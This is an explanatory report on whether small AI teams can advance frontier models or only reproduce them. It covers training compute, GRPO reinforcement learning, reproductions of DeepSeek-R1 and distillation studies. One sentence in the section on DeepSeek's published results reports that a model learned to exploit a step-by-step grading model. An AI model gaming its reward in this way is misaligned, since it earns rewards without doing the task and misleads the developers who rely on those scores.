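# Can small teams advance frontier AI, or only reproduce it?

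## The question and the basic terms

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer, a proof or working software. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable models. Much smaller groups have repeatedly reproduced what those companies achieved first, most visibly after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 for anyone to download.

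People draw opposite lessons from such episodes. Some conclude that a halt at the big companies would achieve little, because small groups would carry on without them. Others conclude that the small groups would stall soon after the big companies stopped, because they would have nothing new to copy. The question is whether small teams would also stop if the leaders did, or carry on past them. The phrase "catching up" obscures this question, since a team can catch up many times without ever showing that it could take the next step alone.

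The frontier is the highest general capability that any existing AI model has reached at a given date. In policy writing, the word can also refer to models above some threshold of risk. Toner and Fist distinguish these two meanings in *Regulating the AI Frontier* and point out that a risk threshold would in time include models far behind the state of the art. This report uses the first meaning because its question is whether small teams can surpass the best existing models.

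A leader is a developer whose models define the frontier, and a follower is one that reaches a capability after a leader has shown it. A small team has up to a few dozen people and between one eight-chip server and a few thousand chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sorts developers by how much they spend on computing, and in its model the big spenders reach new capabilities first. The definitions here don't assume that a small team has to be a follower, because that is the question in dispute.

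### How developers make a language model

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. The program repeats this for trillions of tokens. A model usually has billions of weights.

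For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but has not been further trained to reason at length or act as an assistant.

Developers track this stage by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over a large sample of tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale, where that model would score 4. Lower is better on both. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of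 harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. However, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training at all, so it does not capture that stage's effects.

That later stage turns the base model into something people can use. Part of it is imitation, in which the developer supplies good answers and trains the model to produce similar ones. The rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. When the reward comes from human preferences, people rank answers, and developers usually train another model on those rankings to stand in for the people. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead uses a program to check whether the answer is right. Raschka's *The State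 of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* gives the examples of a calculator for mathematics and a compiler for code.

Suppose a model attempts one maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. A simplified version of the method that DeepSeek used compares each score with this average, which puts the right attempts 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. It then updates the model to make text like the right attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. The developer needs only problems with checkable answers, without written solutions, and a model that can solve them some of the time. If all eight attempts failed, there would be nothing to reinforce.

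A training recipe is the data, algorithms, settings and order of steps that produce a model. Some developers release open weights, which are model parameters that anyone may download, run and train further. But a file of parameters does not list the training texts or the settings that the developer tried and abandoned. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) uses a disclosure checklist with separate items for the computing used, the type and amount of hardware, and the duration of the final training run. A developer can release a model while leaving any of these out.

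A scaffold is software that calls a trained model many times and combines or checks its answers. It can make the whole system more capable without changing the model's weights.

### Measuring the computing

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, and the total number used in training measures how much computing a model took. There is a standard approximation for it:

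total FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. (For models that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active ones.) Roughly two of the six operations go on making the prediction, and the other four on working out the correction. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the formula to a list of open models. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 8 billion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For comparison, Pilz and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4 as the first training run to pass 10²⁵.

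Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token, because the model must first write the text it trains on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8 operations per parameter for each token written, or 10 if the method also compares the model with a fixed reference copy. The stage can still take little compute overall if it uses few tokens.

If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, a server with eight of them running nonstop for a year performs about 10²³ operations. Training Qwen3-8B on that server would take about 17 years. Two thousand such chips would do it in under a month and would reach 10²⁵ operations in about five months. The term "small team" therefore covers groups with very different prospects, and a claim about small teams needs to specify how much hardware they have. These totals cover only the training run itself,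 not the experiments a developer needs to settle on a recipe.

FLOP counts arithmetic and ignores how well the developer used it. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lowers the computing needed for a given capability. The usual way to size an improvement is its compute-equivalent gain: how many times more computing the old method would need to match the new one. Pilz and colleagues write performance as a function of the computing budget, p = f(b). In that notation, a new method with a gain of g satisfies

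f_new(b) = f_old(g × b).

With a gain of 3, a budget of b does what 3b did before.

### Four things a small team might do

Reproduction means rerunning a published recipe that someone else has already shown to work. The team gathers the data, follows the steps and checks that its model reaches the reported scores. This takes skill, and the team must often fill gaps in the recipe by experiment, but it knows that the result is achievable.

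A small team can train its own model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. The team sends the stronger model a large set of questions, collects the answers, often with the reasoning written out, and trains its model to produce similar text. The team doesn't need to know how the stronger model was built.

A team can also invent a method that improves training, such as a way to filter data or a change to the network's design or the reinforcement learning algorithm. To test the method, the team compares models trained with the old and new methods on the same budget. The new method should produce the better model, and both models can be small.

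Finally, a team can move the frontier by building a general model more capable than any other. Beating everyone at one task does not move the frontier in this sense, though it is a real achievement. AlphaFold, for example, whose training Pilz and colleagues put at only 10²⁰ FLOP, is powerful at predicting the shapes of proteins but cannot draft a contract or debug a program.

The easiest mistake in arguments about small teams is to treat inventing a method as moving the frontier. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader trained the best existing model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a small team has only 10²⁴ FLOP available. The team invents a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 3, so its next model is as good as one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the old method. The method is a real advance in training, but the model is still behind the frontier by a factor of about 33 in equivalent compute. If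 the leader then reads the team's paper and trains again with the same amount of compute, it gets the equivalent of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the gap returns to a factor of 100. A leader can also move the frontier without a new idea, by using more compute with the old method.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of more efficient training. The *access effect* lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the *performance effect* raises what each developer, including the richest, can reach with a fixed budget. If the leader's model stops improving and the team's gains of 3 simply multiply, four gains make 81 and five make 243, and the fifth carries the team past the leader. So one invention does not necessarily move the frontier, but a long enough run of them might. This arithmetic does not show whether small teams produce such a run without leaders to learn from, or whether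 a gain measured on a small model holds on a large one. Some improvements have a *scale-dependent gain*, which grows with the amount of computing used, so a team with little computing may hardly detect it.

### What a leader can give away

Followers rarely start from nothing. What they start from can be any of four things, and each saves them a different cost.

Merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to replicate it, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Information Hazards*, a 2011 paper on the harms that can come from spreading true information. The news saves followers from searching in the wrong places and makes the spending easier to justify, because they know the project isn't impossible. Rich developers need this kind of knowledge too. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* suggests that DeepMind and Google's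 AI labs were held back from building models like OpenAI's GPT-3 by a lack of insight into how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size.

A leader can also publish its method, which spares followers the failed runs and the slow search for settings that work. *Publication decisions for large language models, and their impacts* (Cottier, 2022) argues that details of algorithms and settings reduce the computing needed to replicate a model, though the follower must still pay for the final training run. Leaders now publish less about their methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Methods still spread through leaks and employees who change jobs.

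A team that downloads a model's weights does not have to repeat the training run that produced them. Qwen3-8B's weights are 8 billion numbers, about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, and they are the result of 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations that somebody else paid for. A small team can start from them and go straight to the later stage of training. To make the next base model, it would still need a recipe and the computing power to run it. Weights can also reach others through theft.

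Leaders sell access to a model's outputs through a chat window or an interface that lets other software call the model. A follower can distil the model by training on these outputs, which saves the labour of producing good training examples. It can also use the model in its own research, or build a scaffold around it, without training anything. Leaders can withdraw only this one of the four, because they can close an account but cannot recall a paper or file that thousands of people have copied. If the leaders stopped releasing work, small teams would keep what had already been released but would have no new results from them to learn from.

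### The frontier-only ban

A frontier-only ban forbids work that exceeds the current frontier and permits everything at or below it. Actual proposals differ in what they would restrict. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers a temporary pause on improving frontier models as one option, while If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* would limit research into better training methods. Under a frontier-only ban, a team could legally reproduce or distill an existing model but not build one beyond the frontier. Invention is an awkward case for such a ban, because a team can develop a better method using only models far below the frontier.

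If small teams can only reproduce what a few large companies have done, the rule can work by binding those companies, because nobody else would get past the point where they stopped. If small teams can advance further on their own, the rule must also cover them while still permitting most of their daily work.

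## Reproducing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. Nearly everyone who tried to rebuild o1 measured their results on the same exam. The two AIME papers set each year contain 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points and small differences in score mean little.

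In its announcement, OpenAI said that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that accuracy kept rising with more of this training and more time to think. The announcement did not include the algorithm, the reward, the training problems or the base model. OpenAI also hid o1's raw chains of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Other teams therefore knew that the result was possible and roughly what kind of training produced it, but not whether it also needed something more elaborate, such as a search through partial solutions or a second model that graded every step.

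### What DeepSeek published and withheld

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its own base model, V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The training used only reinforcement learning, with no worked solutions to imitate, and raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 math exam from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added rounds of imitation and more reinforcement learning, which made the model readable and better at general requests. R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam, only slightly higher than R1-Zero, so most of the reproductions below aimed at R1-Zero.

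DeepSeek released the weights of both models and of six smaller models distilled from R1, and it published the algorithm, the reward rules and the main settings. It did not release the training problems or the training code. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, says that so many groups had to experiment for themselves because the data and training configurations were missing.

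In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, whose supplement filled some of the gaps. It lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, plus some bug-fixing tasks, for a total of between 80,000 and 90,000. But the paper's training figures imply about 208,000 questions, because R1-Zero trained on 32 questions a step for 10,400 steps, which the paper describes as 1.6 passes through the data. Either the list is incomplete or the run used a different set, and outsiders cannot tell which without the data.

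The supplement also reports two expensive experiments that failed, which later teams can skip. DeepSeek tried using a model to grade each step of the reasoning, but found that the model being trained learned to exploit the grader. It also tried the kind of tree search that had worked for Go, but found that text offers far too many possible next moves.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours. The supplement puts the total for R1-Zero and R1 at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. That total leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model and, much more importantly, the base model. V3-Base trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula its pretraining took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took less than a twentieth of that, even if every chip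 sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second throughout, which is generous for a stage that spends much of its time writing text. Judged by arithmetic alone, one eight-chip server would need about 17 months for the reinforcement learning and 33 years for the pretraining. (In practice the model would not fit: DeepSeek's instructions for merely running it use 16 chips.)

### How the training works

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in 2024. One step goes as follows.

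1. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question. For R1-Zero, G was 16.
2. A program scores each answer 1 or 0, by comparing it with a stored solution in mathematics or by running tests on code. A second reward, also 1 or 0 in most versions, checks that the model has put its reasoning between the required markers.
3. The program turns each score r_i into an advantage, which measures how much better that answer did than the rest of its group:

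A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

4. The training program adjusts the weights to favour answers with positive advantages over those with negative ones.

The earlier example, with two right answers out of eight and a mean of 0.25, left out the division by the standard deviation, which here is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Dividing by it gives each right answer an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. If only one answer in eight were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, so right answers are reinforced more strongly when they are rare. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. The format reward also stops having an effect once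 every answer follows the format, because adding 1 to every score changes no advantage.

The update has two brakes. Let ρ_i be the probability of answer i under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO maximises the group average of

min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D

The clip function holds ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a right answer from the example contributes more to the objective as its probability rises, until it has risen by 20%. This limits how much one lucky group can change the model. D measures how far the model has drifted from a frozen reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek set β at 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

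R1-Zero's training run produced 512 answers per step, about 5.3 million in all. The answers grew longer during training, although DeepSeek did not ask for longer answers. The model began to recheck its work and try alternatives, and late in training the word "wait" became much more common in its reasoning.

GRPO turned out not to be essential. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how well an answer will score, and uses that prediction in place of GRPO's group mean. In the supplement, DeepSeek reports that PPO did much worse than GRPO when the parameter λ had its usual value of 0.95, but nearly caught up at λ = 1. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also settled on λ = 1 in their own experiments for *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. PPO performs similarly to GRPO at this setting because, with no discount for later rewards, its formula reduces to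 the final score minus the predicted score, which is GRPO's calculation with a learned baseline. GRPO's practical advantage is that it saves the memory and computing that the second network would need.

### The open reproductions

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, posted a reproduction called SimpleRL on 25 January, within a week of R1's release. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight base model with 7 billion parameters that the Chinese company Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. After they trained it with PPO on 8,000 problems, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 33.3% (five problems to ten). On MATH, an easier collection of competition problems, its score rose from 52.4% to 77.2%. When the group instead trained the same base model to imitate written solutions to those 8,000 problems, it scored 3.3% on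 the AIME, so the gain did not come simply from seeing the problems.

Zeng and colleagues say that they completed many of these experiments before DeepSeek released R1, and that they arrived at a similar method independently. If so, a university group found the central idea itself rather than copying it from DeepSeek. But it did so four months after o1 had shown that reinforcement learning could produce long, self-correcting reasoning, and it started from a base model that Alibaba had paid for.

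The cheapest reproduction was TinyZero, by Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley, also in January 2025. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to check and revise its attempts for less than $30 of computing. TinyZero reproduced the mechanism in only one game and did not approach R1's general ability in mathematics. Open-R1, a project of the American company Hugging Face, set out to rebuild the whole pipeline in public. One of its main products was a set of 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by R1, so that part of the project was distillation rather than reinforcement learning.

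The fairest comparisons use Qwen2.5-32B, because DeepSeek ran its own reinforcement learning on that open base model and published a score of 47.0% on AIME 2024. Hu and colleagues, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, trained the same model on 129,000 problems and reached 48.1%. They released their code, data and weights. The 1.1-point gap is a third of one problem on the test, so their result is best read as matching DeepSeek's.

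Open-Reasoner-Zero also reports needing only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek, but its steps were much bigger, and it generated about twice as many answers in total. Each step used 128 questions with 64 answers apiece, or 8,192 answers, and the run lasted about 1,200 steps, for a total of nearly 10 million answers. DeepSeek's run used 512 answers a step for a little over 10,000 steps, or somewhat more than 5 million answers.

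*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reached 50% from the same base model in half of DeepSeek's steps, and released its code and data. The team's first attempt, with plain GRPO, had stalled at 30%. Four changes to the algorithm made up the difference, one of which was to replace groups of answers that were all right or all wrong with new ones. DeepSeek's published description was a starting point, but even a team at one of China's largest technology companies needed its own changes to match DeepSeek's score.

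Two projects led from Berkeley started with models that DeepSeek had already trained on text written by R1. DeepScaleR (February 2025) took the smallest of these distilled models, with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it on about 40,000 problems for about $4,500, using some 3,800 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Its AIME score rose from 28.9% to 43.1%. The project's title says it surpassed o1-preview, OpenAI's first release of o1, but OpenAI lists o1-preview at 44.6% on that exam. DeepCoder (April 2025), made with Together AI, trained the 14-billion-parameter distilled model on 24,000 programming problems, using 32 Nvidia H100 chips for two and a half weeks. It scored 60.6% on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, level with OpenAI's o3-mini at a low-effort setting. Both projects show that small teams can improve an existing reasoning model cheaply, but not that they could have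 made one without R1.

| Model | Starting point | Training problems | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671B | Not released | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek's 32B run | Qwen2.5-32B | Not released | 47.0% |
| SimpleRL-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 | 33.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 | 48.1% |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | 50% |
| DeepScaleR | R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 40,000 | 43.1% |

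None of these reproductions came close to R1 or R1-Zero on the AIME. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO matched DeepSeek's own result with the same 32-billion-parameter model, a score about 30 points lower. DeepCoder, which was built with R1's help, came closest to R1, but only in programming, where R1 scored 65.9% on LiveCodeBench.

### How much the base model contributes

The size of the base model explains much of that 30-point gap. Using essentially the same method, DeepSeek got 47.0% with the 32-billion-parameter model and 77.9% with the 671-billion-parameter model. Hu and colleagues applied one recipe to four sizes of Qwen2.5, which scored 1.0% at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.5% at 1.5 billion, 17.9% at 7 billion and 48.1% at 32 billion.

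Model size alone does not determine whether this training works. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. Yet Zeng and colleagues doubled the score of a 7-billion-parameter model with only 8,000 problems, most likely because their base model had already learned a great deal of mathematics in pretraining.

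In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only brings out what the model learned in pretraining. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher when k was small, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds.

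Training can make a model far more useful while narrowing the range of problems it can solve, an effect researchers call sharpening. In a hypothetical case, a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second, so its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve only one.

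Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that most such training stops too early. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some tasks, mainly logic puzzles, that the starting model failed no matter how many times it tried. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested when each side is right, using artificial problems so that the experimenters knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning added ability when the problems were just beyond what the model could already do, but added little when pretraining had already covered them or when they were far too hard.

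*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, by about 21 points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by about 24 points, and rewarding correct answers by about 29. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement had to come from the model. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping tends to reinforce whatever a model already does most often. Qwen2.5-Math often works through problems by writing code, and it is more accurate when it does. Training with random rewards made it do this more often. Llama and OLMo models, which lack this tendency, gained little or nothing.

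In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues proposed another explanation, that the model had already seen the test. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it completed the rest word for word more than half the time. It almost never could on a test published after the model. Training on freshly generated arithmetic problems helped, but only when the rewards were accurate, not random. Zhang and colleagues report that several public training sets built after R1 also contained MATH-500 problems.

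These results weaken the evidence from any reproduction that relies on a small Qwen model and MATH-500, and SimpleRL's 25-point gain on MATH should be treated with some caution. Part of such a gain may also come from tidier output. Zeng and colleagues observed that their base model tended to mix code and prose in its answers, and that training quickly stopped this.

Some of this work should not be discounted. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, after Alibaba had released Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek had released R1, so neither model can have trained on its problems. R1 solved 75% of them, compared with 79.8% of the 2024 problems. The score of Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model fell further, from 48.1% to 36.0%, but that is still far higher than a model could get by recalling old problems. The gains also extend beyond Qwen. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a follow-up by the Hong Kong group,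 ran the training on ten base models, including Llama and Mistral ones, and found substantial improvement in most of them.

Leaders may also have contributed to the base models unintentionally. DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that the web pages in V3-Base's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add them deliberately. To check whether earlier exposure to reasoning models explained its results, DeepSeek used the same method to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. The method therefore works on a base model that cannot have seen o1's output, though the scores are modest.

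### Reproduction at full scale

By mid-2026 researchers at Ant Group, a large Chinese financial technology company, and three universities had matched R1-Zero using Ant's own base model. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) started from Ling-2.5-1T, which has a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token. After reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions, the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, 11 points above R1-Zero. It scored 84.2% on AIME 2026, whose problems are less likely to have leaked into its training data. Further stages, including a round in which the base model learned from shortened versions of the trained model's answers, raised the AIME 2026 score to about 93%.

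In the same work, Tang and colleagues applied the first stage of training to a smaller Ling model with 104 billion parameters, 7.4 billion of them active. It reached 71.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 89.1% for the larger model, which is further evidence that the base model matters. They also suggest a resolution to the argument about sharpening, in which training has an initial phase of discovering ways of reasoning that the base model hardly used, followed by a much longer phase of sharpening them.

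DeepSeek's recipe did not work without changes. The team used one program to write the answers and another to update the weights, and the two computed slightly different probabilities for the same text. In tests on the smaller Ling model, these differences grew until training collapsed after about 800 steps. The team fixed this by changing how it calculated the probability ratio. Training also crashed when the team removed the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, although Hu and colleagues had got their best results without one. Because a setting that helps in one team's system can ruin training in another's, each team that moves to a new base model still needs to experiment, even with several published recipes available.

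The reinforcement learning in *Ring-Zero* was within a small team's means. The paper has 16 authors, and the training used 320 Nvidia H200 chips. Pretraining the base model would be much harder for a small team. Every trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which would keep an eight-chip server busy for nearly four years. A team at the upper end of the range, with two thousand chips, could do the computation for a model like V3-Base in about seven weeks, if it already had the data and a recipe that worked the first time.

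The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, has come closest to doing all of this in the open. In November 2025 it released Olmo 3 with its pretraining data, code and weights, and it ran R1-Zero-style training on its own 7-billion-parameter base model. But it first trained its stronger 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on reasoning generated by other developers' models.

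## Distillation from stronger models

In distillation, a student model learns from a stronger teacher model. The Allen Institute used this method for the stronger of its own models. Distillation can bring a small team close to a leader for very little money, but only after someone else has built the teacher.

### Two ways to copy a teacher

A student can learn from all the probabilities that the teacher gives to possible next tokens, or only from the text that the teacher wrote. In the first form, the training program compares the two models at every position in a text and minimises

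L_full = Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v) × ln( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

where t runs over the positions, v runs over the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token v after the same preceding text. The loss is zero when the two models agree completely. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, to which the teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss at that position is 0.7 × ln(1.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.67) + 0.1 × ln(0.5), or about 0.085.

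In the second form, the student sees only the token the teacher chose. Zhang and colleagues write the loss as

L_text = −average of ln p_S(c | q)

where q is a question and c is the teacher's whole written answer, including its reasoning. This is the pretraining loss applied to the teacher's text. If the teacher wrote the first of the three tokens, the student's loss there is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and the student learns nothing about how likely the teacher found the other two. Over many samples, both forms pull the student towards the same probabilities, because the teacher writes each token as often as its probability implies. The first form simply extracts more from each position.

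But the first form requires the teacher's next-token probabilities, which outsiders rarely have. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) points out that users of a commercial model can send it any question but cannot see these probabilities. Comparing probabilities is also awkward when the teacher and student divide text into different tokens. The projects below all trained on written answers, even when the teacher had open weights.

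### DeepSeek's comparison on a 32B model

DeepSeek tested distillation against reinforcement learning on the same open base model, Qwen2.5-32B. For one version, it ran reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. For the other, it used no reinforcement learning and trained the model to imitate 800,000 examples produced with R1, about 600,000 of them reasoning problems. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, where GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions:

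| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled version scored higher on every test, by almost 26 points on the AIME. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was not a weak baseline, since the best open reproductions on that base model reached only 48% to 50%. DeepSeek concluded that a small model trained directly would need enormous computing power and might still not match a distilled one.

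This comparison excludes the cost of making R1. A team with no stronger model to distill would have to use the method in the left-hand column or first build a larger base model. DeepSeek added that further advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### How few examples are enough

Several groups then studied how much of the teacher's output a student needs. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that 1,000 examples were enough. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning for each. They removed questions that Qwen models could already solve, then picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. That is about 7 chip-hours, or $14 at the $2 an hour DeepSeek used for its estimate. This excludes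 the cost of generating and filtering the 59,029 answers.

The starting model solved 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, and the trained model solved 15. While the trained model was answering, the software could also replace each marker that would end its reasoning with the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. This raised its score to 17, compared with the teacher's 18.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on the chosen thousand gave 50.0%, while training on a thousand random examples under the same conditions gave 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 used 394 chip-hours and gave 53.3%, only one more problem solved than with the chosen thousand.

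In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on even fewer examples, 817 selected from tens of millions of problems. It scored 57.1% on AIME 2024, 44.5% on AIME 2025 and 94.8% on MATH-500. They present the AIME 2024 score as a rise from 6.5%, which was the score of earlier models trained on far larger sets of ordinary solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 26.7% before this training, so LIMO's own training added about 30 points rather than 50.

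Both groups explain their results by saying that the base model already learned to reason in pretraining and that a few good examples bring that ability out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats this explanation for s1. The explanation fits the evidence that reinforcement learning often sharpens what a base model can already do. The $14 figure therefore excludes the cost of the base model, which is the expensive part.

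Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, instead built a set of 1.2 million examples after more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose them. If each example were 10,000 tokens long, training a 7-billion-parameter student on the set once would take about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a little under two days on an eight-chip server. Generating the answers would take at least as much compute. A small team can afford this final run, but Guha and colleagues note that the earlier experiments are too expensive for many researchers.

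The student model OpenThinker3-7B scored 69.0% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025, where it beat DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 by 15 points. Its developers also claim a lead of 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond, but they measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2%, while DeepSeek reported 49.1%. Using DeepSeek's figure would cut the lead to under 5 points.

*OpenThoughts* found, surprisingly, that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although it scores lower on most of the tests. With everything else held constant, a student trained on QwQ-32B's answers averaged 71.6% on mathematics, compared with 64.8% for one trained on R1's. A small team therefore does not necessarily need the best model as its teacher, at least when the student is small.

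### What copying leaves behind

Distillation looked much less promising in 2023. Gudibande and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and general academic subjects, the models barely improved on their base models and sometimes did worse. They had learned to imitate ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, but their answers were often wrong.

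Imitating one narrow skill worked far better than imitating ChatGPT broadly. A student model trained on 6,000 synthetic questions about facts in Wikipedia came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question. Gudibande and colleagues attributed the failure of broad imitation to weak base models and advised open developers to build better ones.

Developers trained later models on far more mathematical text. Ye and colleagues point out that Llama 2 trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, whereas Llama 3 trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical text alone. The teachers' text also changed. Reasoning models write out their working, so a student model can imitate the steps as well as the conclusion. Mathematics exams have right answers, so a student model cannot pass one by imitating only the teacher's style.

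Part of the 2023 finding still holds: students improve mainly at what their examples cover. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a study of training data for models that carry out tasks with software tools, reports results for two of the 7-billion-parameter students above. On its nine tests, OpenThinker3-7B averaged 0.6% and DeepSeek's student of R1 averaged 0.5%. Both models can solve competition mathematics, but their training included very little of this kind of work.

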